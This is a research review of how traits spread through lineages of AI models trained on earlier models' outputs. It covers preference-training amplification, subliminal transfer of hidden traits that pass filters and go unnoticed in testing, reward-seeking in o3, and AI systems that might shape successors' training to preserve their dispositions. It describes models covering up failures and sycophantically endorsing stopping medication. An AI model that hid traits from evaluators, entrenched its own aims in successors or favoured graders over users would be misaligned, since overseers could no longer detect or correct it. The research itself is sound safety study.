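Suppose the original model covers up failures 1% of the time, the first model with the trait does so 2% of the time, and k is 0.5. After five more rounds, the rate rises to 68% under continued training and falls back to about 1% under restarted training.

If k were greater than 1, restarted training would amplify the trait too. This may explain the one exception Roe and colleagues found, which occurred with a learning rate held constant throughout training and a large dataset in every generation. Even then, the trait stopped growing after the second generation, which the calculation doesn't predict.

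The researchers found no amplification when they repeatedly trained a single model on its own documents without restarting it. Amplification required both continued training and pressure in one direction, which came from contrasting new, preferred answers with older, rejected ones. Traits grew whether the rejected answers came from the original model or from the generation just before the one that wrote the preferred answers.

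These results fit the earlier mathematics of repeated curation, since each round in the continued chains penalized distance from the latest model, not from the original. Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many rounds of preference training build on one another. The experiment assumes that users always prefer the newer answer, but real users might stop preferring it once a trait became annoying.

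### Coherence and variety

Amplification usually made the models worse at writing. Under supervised fine-tuning, the most superstitious models answered almost entirely in emojis, and the most hopeless ones repeated apologies. Continued preference training did less damage. GPT-4o-mini still rated most of the answers as coherent, but sentences had become much shorter by the fourth generation.

Roe and colleagues describe this loss of coherence as a natural deterrent, since a model that produces only emojis is unlikely to mislead anyone. The models amplified for sycophancy, however, remained fluent on the surface while they praised users for stopping medication or replacing surgery with essential oils, so a developer who relied on incoherence as a warning would have missed the problem.

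A trait can also strengthen without narrowing the model's output. Roe and colleagues measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next words at each step. During continued preference training for faith in luck, the branching factor rose along with the trait, so the models expressed it in less predictable language. The branching factor fell sharply only in the three runs where coherence also collapsed.

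The branching factor measures variety in wording, though, and a model can express one disposition in many ways. If C rose from 1% of outputs to 90% and appeared in a thousand different phrasings, the branching factor could rise while the variety of dispositions fell. Someone monitoring a lineage would need to measure variety in both wording and dispositions.

### The training stage that sets expressed values

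Preference training changes a trait only if the preferred and rejected answers differ in that trait. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that standard preference data often lack this contrast. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and, at regular intervals, asked them 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

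Supervised fine-tuning had the larger effect, and it acted quickly. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points. That share was close to its peak after 9% of the training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, its share of neutral answers barely rose, while its share of supportive answers rose by 15 points.

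Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the neutrality came from GPT-3.5, which wrote many of the WildChat answers and tended to avoid taking sides. If so, one model passed on a disposition to others through ordinary conversations, without anyone trying to instil it.

The later preference training usually changed much less. In a comparison covering abortion, immigration and climate change, direct preference optimization moved no category of answer by more than 13 points. The researchers attribute this to the training pairs, in which the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. When they built pairs that clearly differed in values, preference training could reshape the model's answers.

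The paper's summary that preference training rarely realigns values is a little too strong, because one preference method, SimPO, raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 percentage points using standard data.

In each of Roe and colleagues' pairs, one answer came from a model with the trait and the other from a model with less of it or none, a contrast that ordinary data often lack. An AI system could therefore try to preserve a disposition at either stage, by writing the example answers or by choosing pairs that differ in the disposition.

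### Biases already present in a model

Two other groups studied biases that a model already had, rather than traits instilled deliberately, as Roe and colleagues did. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 1,518 American news articles, split equally between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote continuations of passages from those articles, and these continuations became the training set for the next generation. They repeated this process for ten generations, and a separate classifier labelled the political leaning of each synthetic article.

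Before any fine-tuning, the classifier rated 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning. That share rose to 53.7% after training on the balanced human articles and peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation. The centrist share held at about 35%, so left-leaning articles must have almost disappeared.

At least two features of the experiment complicate this result. The researchers generated text deterministically, which is a strong form of sharpening and could by itself eliminate the rarest leaning. The text also became repetitive and incoherent in later generations, and a classifier trained on real journalism may not label such text reliably.

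Keeping 10% real articles in each training set prevented most of the loss of quality and held the right-leaning share to 41.9% in the tenth generation. Keeping all earlier data worked about as well. But when Wang and colleagues started a new chain from centrist articles alone, still with 10% real articles, the text stayed coherent but the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. They conclude that preventing model collapse doesn't necessarily prevent bias from growing.

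That conclusion is reasonable, but the second chain is weak evidence that self-training exaggerated the bias. Real data kept as an anchor pulls a lineage towards the data's own composition, whether or not that composition is desirable. The real articles in this chain presumably came from the same centrist set, so they would have pulled the lineage towards 100% centrist output.

Wang and colleagues also looked inside GPT-2 for separate causes of the changes in political bias and text quality. Of the 9,216 neurons they examined, 3,243 had changes that correlated with changes in bias, and 1,033 had changes that correlated with changes in text quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons, about as many as expected by chance. This fits the idea of separate mechanisms, but correlations can't show which neurons caused either change.

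Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied gender bias in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written professional biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. In each later round, the model generated new biographies and was trained on them, starting from its latest weights. In seeded generation, it continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography. In few-shot generation, it wrote a new biography from three real examples.

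To measure bias, the researchers showed the model a real biography and asked it to choose between two professions. For each profession, they compared its accuracy on men's and women's biographies, then combined the differences into a single gap. They tracked general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. For comparison, they trained another chain repeatedly on the human biographies.

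| Round after the first human training | Seeded: gap | Seeded: MMLU | Few-shot: gap | Few-shot: MMLU | Human text only: gap | Human text only: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 | 12.6 | 40.3 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 | 11.3 | 38.2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 | 12.4 | 36.3 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 | 12.6 | 34.6 |
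| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 | – | – |

In seeded generation, the average gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds, but it grew far more for some professions. When the model had to choose between nurse and physician, its accuracy was initially 9 points lower on male nurses than on female nurses, and 43 points lower by the end. When it had to choose between attorney and paralegal, its accuracy was initially 21 points lower on female attorneys than on male attorneys, and 49 points lower by the end.

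Proskurina and colleagues claim that bias grows before a model's general performance seriously degrades. The first round of seeded generation supports this claim, since the gap rose by 2.7 points while MMLU barely changed. But over the next two rounds the gap stayed level as MMLU fell to 35.5, and the largest increase in bias came only after that. In few-shot generation, the gap peaked early and then shrank as MMLU fell to the level of guessing, so the smaller gap is weak evidence that the model became fairer.

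The chain trained on human text gives a better reason to take the bias seriously. By round 4 it had lost 7.6 points on MMLU, nearly as much as the seeded chain's 8.3, yet its bias gap had not grown. Most of the seeded chain's loss of general knowledge therefore probably came from repeated training on short biographies, regardless of who wrote them, while the increase in bias came from the synthetic text. These results support the idea that bias and degradation can have separate causes more strongly than the idea that one reliably precedes the other.

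The researchers also ran restarted chains, and the results were less regular. In seeded generation, the gap jumped to 17.5 in the first round, dipped to 14.2 in the third and ended at 17.9. In few-shot generation, it ended at 18.9, compared with 13.5 in the continued chain. Restarting mostly prevented amplification in Roe and colleagues' preference training, but it didn't stop this bias from rising. Most of the rise came in the first round, however, so it may reflect a single distortion of the data more than steady growth.

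### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all these experiments, the training data could contain visible examples of the trait. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a trait can also pass through data with no apparent connection to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard anything that isn't a correctly formatted list, then train a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

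Part of the explanation is that the two models start with the same weights. A preference for cats slightly changes the numbers the teacher generates, and when a student with the same starting weights is trained to imitate those numbers, its weights can shift in a direction that also makes it favour cats. Cloud and colleagues proved a limited version of this. If teacher and student share starting weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data can't move the student further from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's training objective.

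Subliminal learning matters for restarted lineages because every generation shares a base model. A training batch could pass on a disposition without containing any visible example of it. Earlier calculations did not allow for this, and treated such a disposition as lost unless the learner reinvented it.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a hidden trait for ten generations. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to prefer owls, and each copy began a separate lineage. In every generation, the model continued 30,000 lists of numbers. A filter kept only the continuations made of digits and punctuation, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on those continuations.

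When asked to choose an animal, the first models always mentioned owls. The next generation did so 56% of the time and the tenth 21% of the time, while the original model never did in 300 answers. The trait faded, but ten generations of strict filtering did not remove it.

These rates may not be typical. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three starting models because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter. Across eight starting models that differed only in random seed, this share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, although all eight always mentioned owls. In a fourth lineage, the first model mostly answered the number prompts with words, so too little data passed the filter to carry the trait, and it died out.

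The trait could also survive without showing in behaviour. During training, every conversation began with the model's default system prompt, a standing instruction that tells it what it is. Without that prompt, the tenth-generation models didn't mention owls in any of 180 answers, but their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the same direction as in models trained to prefer owls.

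To check whether this difference mattered, Vo and colleagues measured how each tenth-generation model's activity differed from the original's and added that difference to an untouched copy of the original. At the highest strength they reported, the copy mentioned owls in 19% of its answers, even without the system prompt. When they added differences from control lineages instead, the copy never mentioned owls. A developer who tested the tenth generation in the wrong context would have concluded that the trait had disappeared, even though the model still carried something that could produce it.

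Researchers disagree about when subliminal learning occurs. Nief and colleagues found it only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that uses fewer computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added weights. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it weakened when they changed the system prompt. In one setting, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the training prompt but in only 13% with an empty one, close to the original model's 9%. They call the effect fragile. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that subliminal learning does not require LoRA.

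The evidence on transfer between different base models also conflicts. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar result for the skill of counting letters. Training on a teacher's filtered, ordinary answers raised a student's accuracy by 32.5 percentage points, to 59.8%, when both shared a base model, but had no such effect on a student from another family.

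*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, however, reports transfer between models that differed in their initial weights, training text, size or architecture. Switching to a new base model might therefore block some hidden traits, but a developer couldn't count on it to block them all.

Testing a student only for its teacher's trait could also miss what the student has learned. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colour preferences and found that a student sometimes gained a related preference more strongly than the one its teacher had. Developers monitoring one disposition might therefore see it disappear from a lineage without noticing that a similar one had replaced it.

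A successor may inherit dispositions without training on its predecessor's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a student only on its own outputs, each scored by another model acting as a judge. The judge's hidden preference reached the student through small differences in the scores. When they removed those differences, the transfer stopped. They also detected no transfer when a judge with the same preference was built on a different base model. A lineage that used its own members as judges could therefore pass on dispositions through scores alone, and filtering the text would not catch them.

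### Dispositions that training itself favours

If the training method rewards a disposition, each generation can acquire it independently rather than inherit it from its predecessor. Reward-seeking, the aim of pleasing whoever grades the model, may be one such disposition.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They took versions from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and taught each one that its grader favored one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. They then observed which behavior it chose. Later versions more often chose the one the grader favored.

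When graders and users want the same thing, good behaviour doesn't show which of them the model aims to satisfy. This method avoids that problem. The result comes from one training run, so it doesn't show how strong the tendency would be in other models. But it is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can shift a large model's apparent aim. The tendency could return in every generation of a restarted lineage, even if developers removed every trace of it from the data.

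*Physics of RL*, an essay based on a mathematical toy model, hypothesizes that more varied training may make reward-seeking more likely to emerge. For example, suppose training reinforces 1,000 successful attempts. If they all come from one kind of task, a trick specific to that task can receive all 1,000 reinforcements. If they come from 100 kinds of task, each specific trick receives about ten, while a general strategy of working out what the grader will reward could still receive all 1,000.

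In the essay's model, reward-seeking can start out extremely rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more diverse the tasks must be, and the relationship roughly follows a power law.

Training on a wide range of tasks helps a lineage keep many skills, but if the hypothesis holds in practice, it could also help one aim displace many narrower habits. Varied tasks would then not be enough to keep the lineage's aims varied, and developers would also need to vary what the graders reward or test for reward-seeking directly.

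### From seeded personas to entrenched goals

The traits in these chains are much shallower than the aims that would matter most in an AI system that controlled its successors' training. Roe and colleagues could instil some of their traits with about 20 examples, and small changes to the training often removed them. An entrenched goal might influence many kinds of behaviour, and the model might act to protect it. None of the chain experiments measured how hard it would be to train away an inherited trait.

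Some students may not have inherited a preference at all. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that if a teacher loves owls and its student then names owls more often, the student may have acquired the preference or only a stronger tendency to think of owls. The difference would matter greatly for a trait such as deception, because a model that often brings up deception is much less worrying than one inclined to deceive.

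Most of the models were also small. GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-0.5B are far weaker than current systems. Roe and colleagues' largest model had 70 billion parameters, but many of their chains used only a few dozen examples per generation. Højmark and colleagues studied a much more capable model, but they followed it through one training run rather than a series of successors.

The models in these chains also could not favour data that would preserve their own traits, because the researchers decided which outputs to keep. Each chain tracked one main trait or bias against the model's ordinary behaviour, so no two aims competed to shape the next generation. A closer test would give several models conflicting aims, tell them that their choices would shape a shared successor, and let them select its training data. Researchers could then compare the result with a chain trained on the same amount of randomly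 selected data.

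## One population or many separate lineages

The calculations and experiments so far mostly followed one lineage at a time, but an AI population could contain many. Such a population can vary within each model, between lineages, and over time, since a lineage's tenth model may behave differently from its first. The variety within models and the differences between lineages can change independently.

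### Isolated lineages and a shared pool

Suppose 100 lineages start from the same first model, which expresses disposition A in 90% of its outputs, B in 9% and C in 1%. Each new model trains only on 100 outputs from its predecessor in the same lineage, and nothing favours any disposition. On average, a lineage has only one disposition left after about 65 generations. Each disposition's chance of being the one that remains equals its starting share, so about 90 lineages end with A, nine with B and one with C. The population therefore roughly keeps the original shares, even though each model has lost all its variety. Two outputs from different lineages express different dispositions 18% of the time, the same rate as for two outputs from the first model.

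Suppose that in each generation someone puts all 10,000 outputs into one pool, shuffles them and deals 100 to each successor. Drift becomes as slow as in a single lineage with batches of 10,000, so one disposition needs about 6,500 generations to take over. Until then, each model is almost as varied as the whole pool. But once a disposition disappears from the pool, every lineage has lost it. All 100 lineages end with the same disposition, which has a 90% chance of being A, a 9% chance of being B and a 1% chance of being C.

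In both cases, one lineage in 100 ends with C on average, but the risks differ. If C is a habit of covering up failures, isolation leaves a 63% chance that at least one lineage always does it, and practically no chance that all of them do. Pooling leaves a 1% chance that all of them do. Isolation is safer if the other lineages can catch the bad one, but pooling is safer if a single bad lineage could do irreparable damage.

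Lineages can become alike without pooling all their outputs. Gilestro notes that the rule for outside samples is a version of the island model, which geneticists use for populations that exchange a few migrants. If each successor trains on one output from the other lineages as well as its own lineage's batch, about a third of the population's diversity consists of differences between lineages. With ten such outputs, the share falls to about 5%. This mixing also lets a lineage regain a disposition it has lost, if another lineage still has it.

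Isolation also gives little protection against a force that acts on every lineage. If all 100 isolated lineages used the rater who scores A at 0, B at 0.5 and C at 1, A would almost certainly disappear from all of them. Chance would still produce some differences, since about 37 lineages would have no C in their first batch and most of those would end with B.

Variety over time is easier to preserve because a developer can store old models. If a lineage has moved from A to B, the developer can restart it from an earlier model that still expressed A.

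### Sixteen small models with one training pool

In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West tested the effect of dividing training data among several models. They split the same set of Wikipedia articles evenly among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and fine-tuned each copy on its share. In each of the ten rounds that followed, the models wrote continuations of passages from those articles. The researchers pooled and shuffled the continuations, divided them equally among the models and trained the models further on them. They ran the experiment with OPT-125M and with GPT-2, which is about the same size.

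They scored each group by its models' average perplexity on unseen Wikipedia text, averaged over all rounds up to a given point. A single model did best only over the first three rounds for OPT-125M and the first two for GPT-2. Over ten rounds, groups of four did best. The 16 models began with high perplexity because each had seen so little text, but they improved over time. When the researchers extended the OPT-125M experiment to 20 rounds, the best number of models kept rising.

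Using several models helped more when the models were larger. With a 350-million-parameter version of OPT, the best number of models over ten rounds rose from four to 16, because the single model deteriorated more and the group of 16 did better. Replacing a tenth of each round's synthetic text with original articles helped the single model most and narrowed the gap between the groups, but barely changed the best number of models.

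Hodel and West suggest that models can correct one another, since text that teaches nothing new to the model that wrote it may still help a model with different gaps. Their main experiment can't isolate this effect, because using more models also left each with less training data, and less training on poor data does less harm. A further experiment, which paired OPT-125M with GPT-2 and gave both the full dataset, better supports their explanation. Each model did better than when paired with a copy of itself.

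These results don't show that isolated lineages last longer, because the models in every group pooled their outputs. Since all models have equal weight, the study's measure of diversity is also just the number of models, so 16 models would still count as 16 if they had become identical. The researchers did find that the spread of perplexity across passages narrowed over the ten rounds in every group, including the largest.

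Perplexity on Wikipedia text can show that models have lost knowledge, vocabulary or the ability to write in an encyclopedia's style, but it reveals very little about their aims. Predicting a Wikipedia article rarely requires a model to decide whether to admit that it failed a task, so a lineage's rate of cover-ups could rise from 1% to 100% without making its predictions any worse. Averaging across models also hides differences between them. To learn about aims, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with models that start with different dispositions, and count those dispositions within and between models in every round.

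### Models that learn from one another

Separate developers may pool data without intending to, because they train on the same web. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) point out that published lists of training data for several model families overlap heavily, and that the web now contains text from many models. They studied what happens when each developer also has some private data.

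In the main experiment, two copies of a small Llama model with one billion parameters trained on a public collection of books. One copy also had private science questions, and the other had private maths problems. In each of 15 rounds, the models trained on a mixture of their original data and a pool of text that both had generated. The researchers varied the share of training data that came from the pool.

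They measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts the right answers better. They also converted the two models' outputs into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and scored how similar the embeddings were, with 1 as the maximum.

| | At the start | After 15 rounds, no pooled text | After 15 rounds, half pooled text | After 15 rounds, only pooled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
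| Loss of science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Loss of maths model on maths | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Loss of science model on maths | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Loss of maths model on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Similarity on science | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Similarity on maths | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Similarity on books | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

When half of the training text came from the pool, each model learned much of the other's subject and lost almost nothing in its own. The models also became more alike on all three kinds of text. Some of this similarity is harmless, since two models that have both learned maths should give similar answers to maths problems. The increase in similarity on the books is harder to explain by shared learning of the two subjects, but more than half of it also occurred without any pooled text, probably because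 both models kept training on the same books.

Vu and colleagues also analysed the process mathematically for linear regression. Each model's expected estimate is a weighted combination of the estimates that the public data and each developer's private data would give separately. At first, a model gives no weight to other developers' private data, but training on pooled text gradually increases that weight. The models have fully homogenized when they all use the same weights. If they train only on the pool, this happens after one round, because they all fit the same data. If each developer keeps reusing its private data, the models can remain somewhat different however long the exchange continues.

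Convergence can improve models' knowledge, because there is often a right answer to converge on. Dispositions could spread the same way, whether or not they are good. A developer that wants its lineage to keep a distinctive disposition would have a reason to retrain on its own examples of that disposition in every round, as the developers in this experiment did with their private data.

### How similar models from different developers already are

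Today's models offer some evidence of how much variety exists between developers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models. For 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Repeated answers from a single model were even more alike, with an average above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Two models from the Qwen family wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

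But answers to the same request will be similar even if their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, and 20% to 32% of the pairs had similarity scores above 0.8. The original study's pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so this baseline similarity explains only part of the effect.

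Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the original study's best-known example, in which models wrote metaphors about time. In 750 new responses from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river, and the rest used many other images. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. They conclude that the published evidence does not establish a hivemind, although it is still striking that four fifths of the responses used the same metaphor.

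One-word answers avoid the problems of embeddings. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models 96 questions such as "Name a tree", up to eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. When the models could pick any word, 46% of their answers were "serendipity". Models that avoided the most common answer often agreed on the next one. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiments named other than ketchup.

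Parikh could compare the models with people in 14 of the categories, counting each model's most frequent answer as its vote. On average, the top answer won 75% of the models' votes, while the top human answer came from 34% of people. The models' votes were as varied as an even split among 2.2 answers, compared with 8.9 for people. The comparison is imperfect because the people were American undergraduates from around 2004 who listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh used only each person's first.

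Researchers disagree about whether models are becoming more alike. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, found that the diversity of outputs, as measured by embeddings, declined over three years of releases. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) measured agreement about which sentences to select from a text, with zero as the level expected by chance. Two models from 2024 scored 0.056, and two from 2026 scored 0.178. Parikh found that models from four of six major providers became more conventional across releases, but recent Claude models reversed the trend in their own provider's line. After separating small models from flagships, Parikh found no clear overall trend.

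*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) may explain part of the disagreement. The study compared 15 models from five families, released between 2024 and 2026, on 25 measures of content, wording and format. Repeated answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Answers from different models moved further apart on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. The distance between models fell by 10% when measured with embeddings of whole answers, but rose by 9.6% when content was compared sentence by sentence. Models can therefore agree more on the general idea while differing more in the details.

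This resembles the effect of isolation, where variety falls within each model but persists between models. But much of the variety between models is in wording and format, such as how they open or close an answer. Models in a population could differ in all these habits and still share the same aim.

Agreement between models doesn't prove that they learned from one another. In the running example, outputs from two isolated lineages match 82% of the time because the lineages started from the same model. Developers likewise start from overlapping human text. Parikh examined three open families of models at several stages of training and found that supervised fine-tuning moved them furthest towards the answers other models give. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) also finds that models have already converged by this stage. But the base models, which had been pretrained but not fine-tuned, already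 leaned the same way. Parikh found that, among the most common answers in a category, base models gave the most popular one the highest probability in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. Fine-tuning seems to strengthen a tendency the models already shared.

Some studies come closer to measuring aims. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* makes models choose between prominent people, companies or countries to measure which they favour and would prefer to see gain influence. According to Parikh, the results show that the models rank the world nearly identically. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's deployment context could change its ranking of countries, so agreement in one setting might not hold in another.

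*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) examined hard choices between competing values and found that models from the same provider tended to prioritize similar values. It focused on cases where models disagreed strongly, so it shows that models from different developers can have different priorities, but not how often they do.

### Merging weights

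Lineages can also mix without exchanging any text. If two models have the same architecture, a developer can merge them by averaging their weights. Public repositories hold thousands of merged models. Merging can combine the skills of several specialized models, but it also dilutes them. If only one of four models has a particular change in its weights, the average contains a quarter of that change.

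Gilestro compared merging with keeping the specialists separate and sending each question to the one trained for it. On hard tasks with 7-billion-parameter models, the merged model answered 41% of questions correctly, the same as the best single specialist. The separate specialists together reached 50%. The merged model did better on easier tasks, where it sometimes beat every specialist.

To see what repeated merging does, Gilestro trained three lineages for six generations, all starting from the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. In each generation, every lineage learned one new skill, such as answering science questions or working out what a pronoun refers to, and reviewed some examples of its earlier skills. The lineages learned the same six skills in different orders. Gilestro then compared several merging rules by measuring accuracy across all six skills.

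| Rule | Accuracy after six generations |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.80 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged model | 0.79 |
| Merge in the early generations, then stop | 0.79 |
| Always merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
| Always merge with a current model from another lineage | 0.27 |

The lineages that always merged with one another kept pace with the unmerged ones for three generations, then fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Merging with a stored ancestor was much less harmful, probably because the ancestor answered questions in the same way as its descendant and lacked only the most recent skills. Lineages that merged with an ancestor still did worse than those that never merged, and no merging rule in this experiment improved on keeping the lineages separate.

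### Conflicting conventions

Gilestro found that training apart for longer did not by itself make models harder to merge. Two image classifiers started from the same network, learned different classes for up to 6.4 times as long as the original training, and still merged successfully. Each had forgotten the other's classes and scored about 50% alone, but the model made by averaging them scored 95.5%. Language models that trained for longer on different tasks merged better.

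Merging failed when the models had learned to respond to the same input in different ways. Gilestro gave two image classifiers conflicting labels for some of the same classes. As the share of classes with conflicting labels rose, the merged network's accuracy fell from 97% to 3%. In a similar test, two language models learned to sort lists in opposite directions when the request did not specify one. With full conflict, each model scored between 23% and 25% under its own sorting rule, and the merged models scored between 2% and 16%.

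Gilestro calls these learned ways of responding conventions. A model can't follow two contradictory conventions when answering the same question, so a merged model must get at least one of them wrong. Asking both models the same questions and counting their disagreements partly predicted the damage from merging. Across 39 pairs of language models, the count had a correlation of 0.45 with that damage, while the similarity of the models' weight changes had almost none.

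Conflict between skills doesn't fully explain the collapse in the six-generation experiment. Two of the six skills had conflicting conventions, one requiring "yes" or "no" and the other "1" or "2". When Gilestro moved both to the last two generations, accuracy began to collapse in the fourth, before either skill had been introduced. Something else that grew over the generations must have determined the timing, perhaps the number of skills or the amount of training each lineage had accumulated.

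Nobody has tested whether conflicting aims have the same effect as conflicting conventions. Two lineages might be hard to merge if they responded to the same situations in opposite ways. If one always admitted a failed task and the other always covered it up, their average couldn't do both and might do neither competently. Developers who kept only successful merges would then leave these lineages separate, which would help preserve the variety between them. An unwanted aim that conflicted with nothing in the other lineage wouldn't make merging harder in this way, so merging could spread it.

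The barrier would also be weak if the aims conflicted only in rare situations. Suppose two lineages respond in opposite ways to one situation in ten thousand. Even if merging ruined that response, average accuracy would hardly change, and a developer who looked only at the average would accept the merge. Testing both models on the same rare situations beforehand could reveal the conflict. Lineages that couldn't merge could still influence each other through text in their training data, so developers who wanted to keep them separate would have to control that data too.

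## Whether lost diversity would fix aims instead of changing them

A lineage that has lost most of its variety does not necessarily have bad aims, and its aims may still be easy to change. A lineage is narrow if its outputs express few dispositions, wrong if those dispositions differ greatly from the ones it started with, and rigid if later training barely changes them.

Any of these can occur without the other two. Suppose again that a lineage starts with 90% A, 9% B and 1% C. If drift leaves only A, the lineage is narrow, but it still behaves much as it did at the start, and a few hundred examples of B might be enough to bring B back. If the shares change to 10% A, 45% B and 45% C, the lineage is wrong in this sense, but more varied than before, and it may respond readily to training. If every generation trains mostly on a large, fixed archive with the original shares, the lineage stays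 varied and close to its starting aims, but it is rigid because the archive outweighs any new batch of data.

A developer could measure rigidity by counting how many new examples it takes to shift a disposition's share by a set amount, then checking whether that number rises over generations. None of the chain experiments did this, so the case for rigidity rests on theory and indirect evidence.

### The argument that aims would set hard

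The argument has four premises:

1. Self-training removes variants, meaning the different dispositions that a lineage's outputs express.
2. Selection can act only on variants that exist.
3. Lost variants do not return.
4. Nothing else changes a lineage's aims.

If all four hold, a lineage that trains itself for long enough ends up with aims that can no longer change. Self-training alone does remove variants, although outside data can slow or stop the loss. Variants would disappear faster if the members of a population scored one another on agreement.

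The best-established premise is that selection needs variety. Ronald Fisher expressed it mathematically in 1930 in his fundamental theorem of natural selection, which *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) derives with simple algebra. A variant's fitness here is the number of copies it leaves in the next generation, relative to the average. According to the theorem, selection raises average fitness in one generation by an amount equal to the variance in fitness between inherited variants.

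For example, suppose a filter passes 40% of outputs that express A and 60% of those that express C. If half of the outputs express each, the average pass rate is 50%. A's fitness is 0.8 and C's is 1.2, so the variance in fitness is 0.04 and, by the theorem, the average pass rate should rise by 4%. C makes up 60% of the outputs that pass, so the next generation's average pass rate is 52%, 4% higher than before. If C starts at 1%, the rise is only about 0.25%. If C is absent, the filter still rejects 60% of outputs, but the lineage doesn't change. The average score in curated training behaves similarly, since the rise that Ferbach and colleagues guaranteed depends on the score's variance.

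Breeders use a related equation for traits that come in degrees:

R = h²S

In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, S is the difference between the average of the selected parents and the average of their whole generation. R is the resulting change in the next generation's average, and h², the heritability, is the share of the variance that comes from inherited differences. Suppose a developer tests 100 models for caution and copies the highest scorers, which average 10 points above the group's average. If 40% of the variance in scores reflects real differences between the models and the rest is luck in the test, the next set of models will average 4 points above the original group.

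If the 100 models are identical, their scores still vary by luck, so the developer can pick a group that scores 10 points above average. But h² is zero, so the next set of models is no more cautious than the last. *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* (Houchmandzadeh, 2013) works through this case, in which the selected group's offspring return exactly to the old average. The breeder's equation also assumes that inherited differences follow a bell curve. Selection distorts that curve, so breeders can't assume that h² stays constant over many generations.

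Training does not have to work by selection, however. Reinforcement learning resembles selection because a model learns only from behaviour that it tries. If it expresses C once in a million attempts, there is a 99% chance that C will not appear in 10,000 attempts. Training on written examples does not have this limit. In a simple mathematical model that turns a score for each disposition into a probability, one example of C raises C's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the current probability of C, so the increase is largest when C is very rare. Even a uniform lineage could therefore change quickly if someone outside it supplied the examples.

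### Whether lost variants return

The strongest support for permanent loss comes from a simulation by Gilestro. A population whose output had collapsed adopted that output as its new reference, the distribution that stands for reality in the model. It never recovered the lost items, whatever real data it received afterwards. This seems to conflict with the earlier formula for outside samples, which allows lost items to return. They probably can't return here because, once the collapsed output becomes the reference, the data the population accepts as real no longer contain them. The same could happen to an AI population if its archive of human text were replaced with its own rewritten version.

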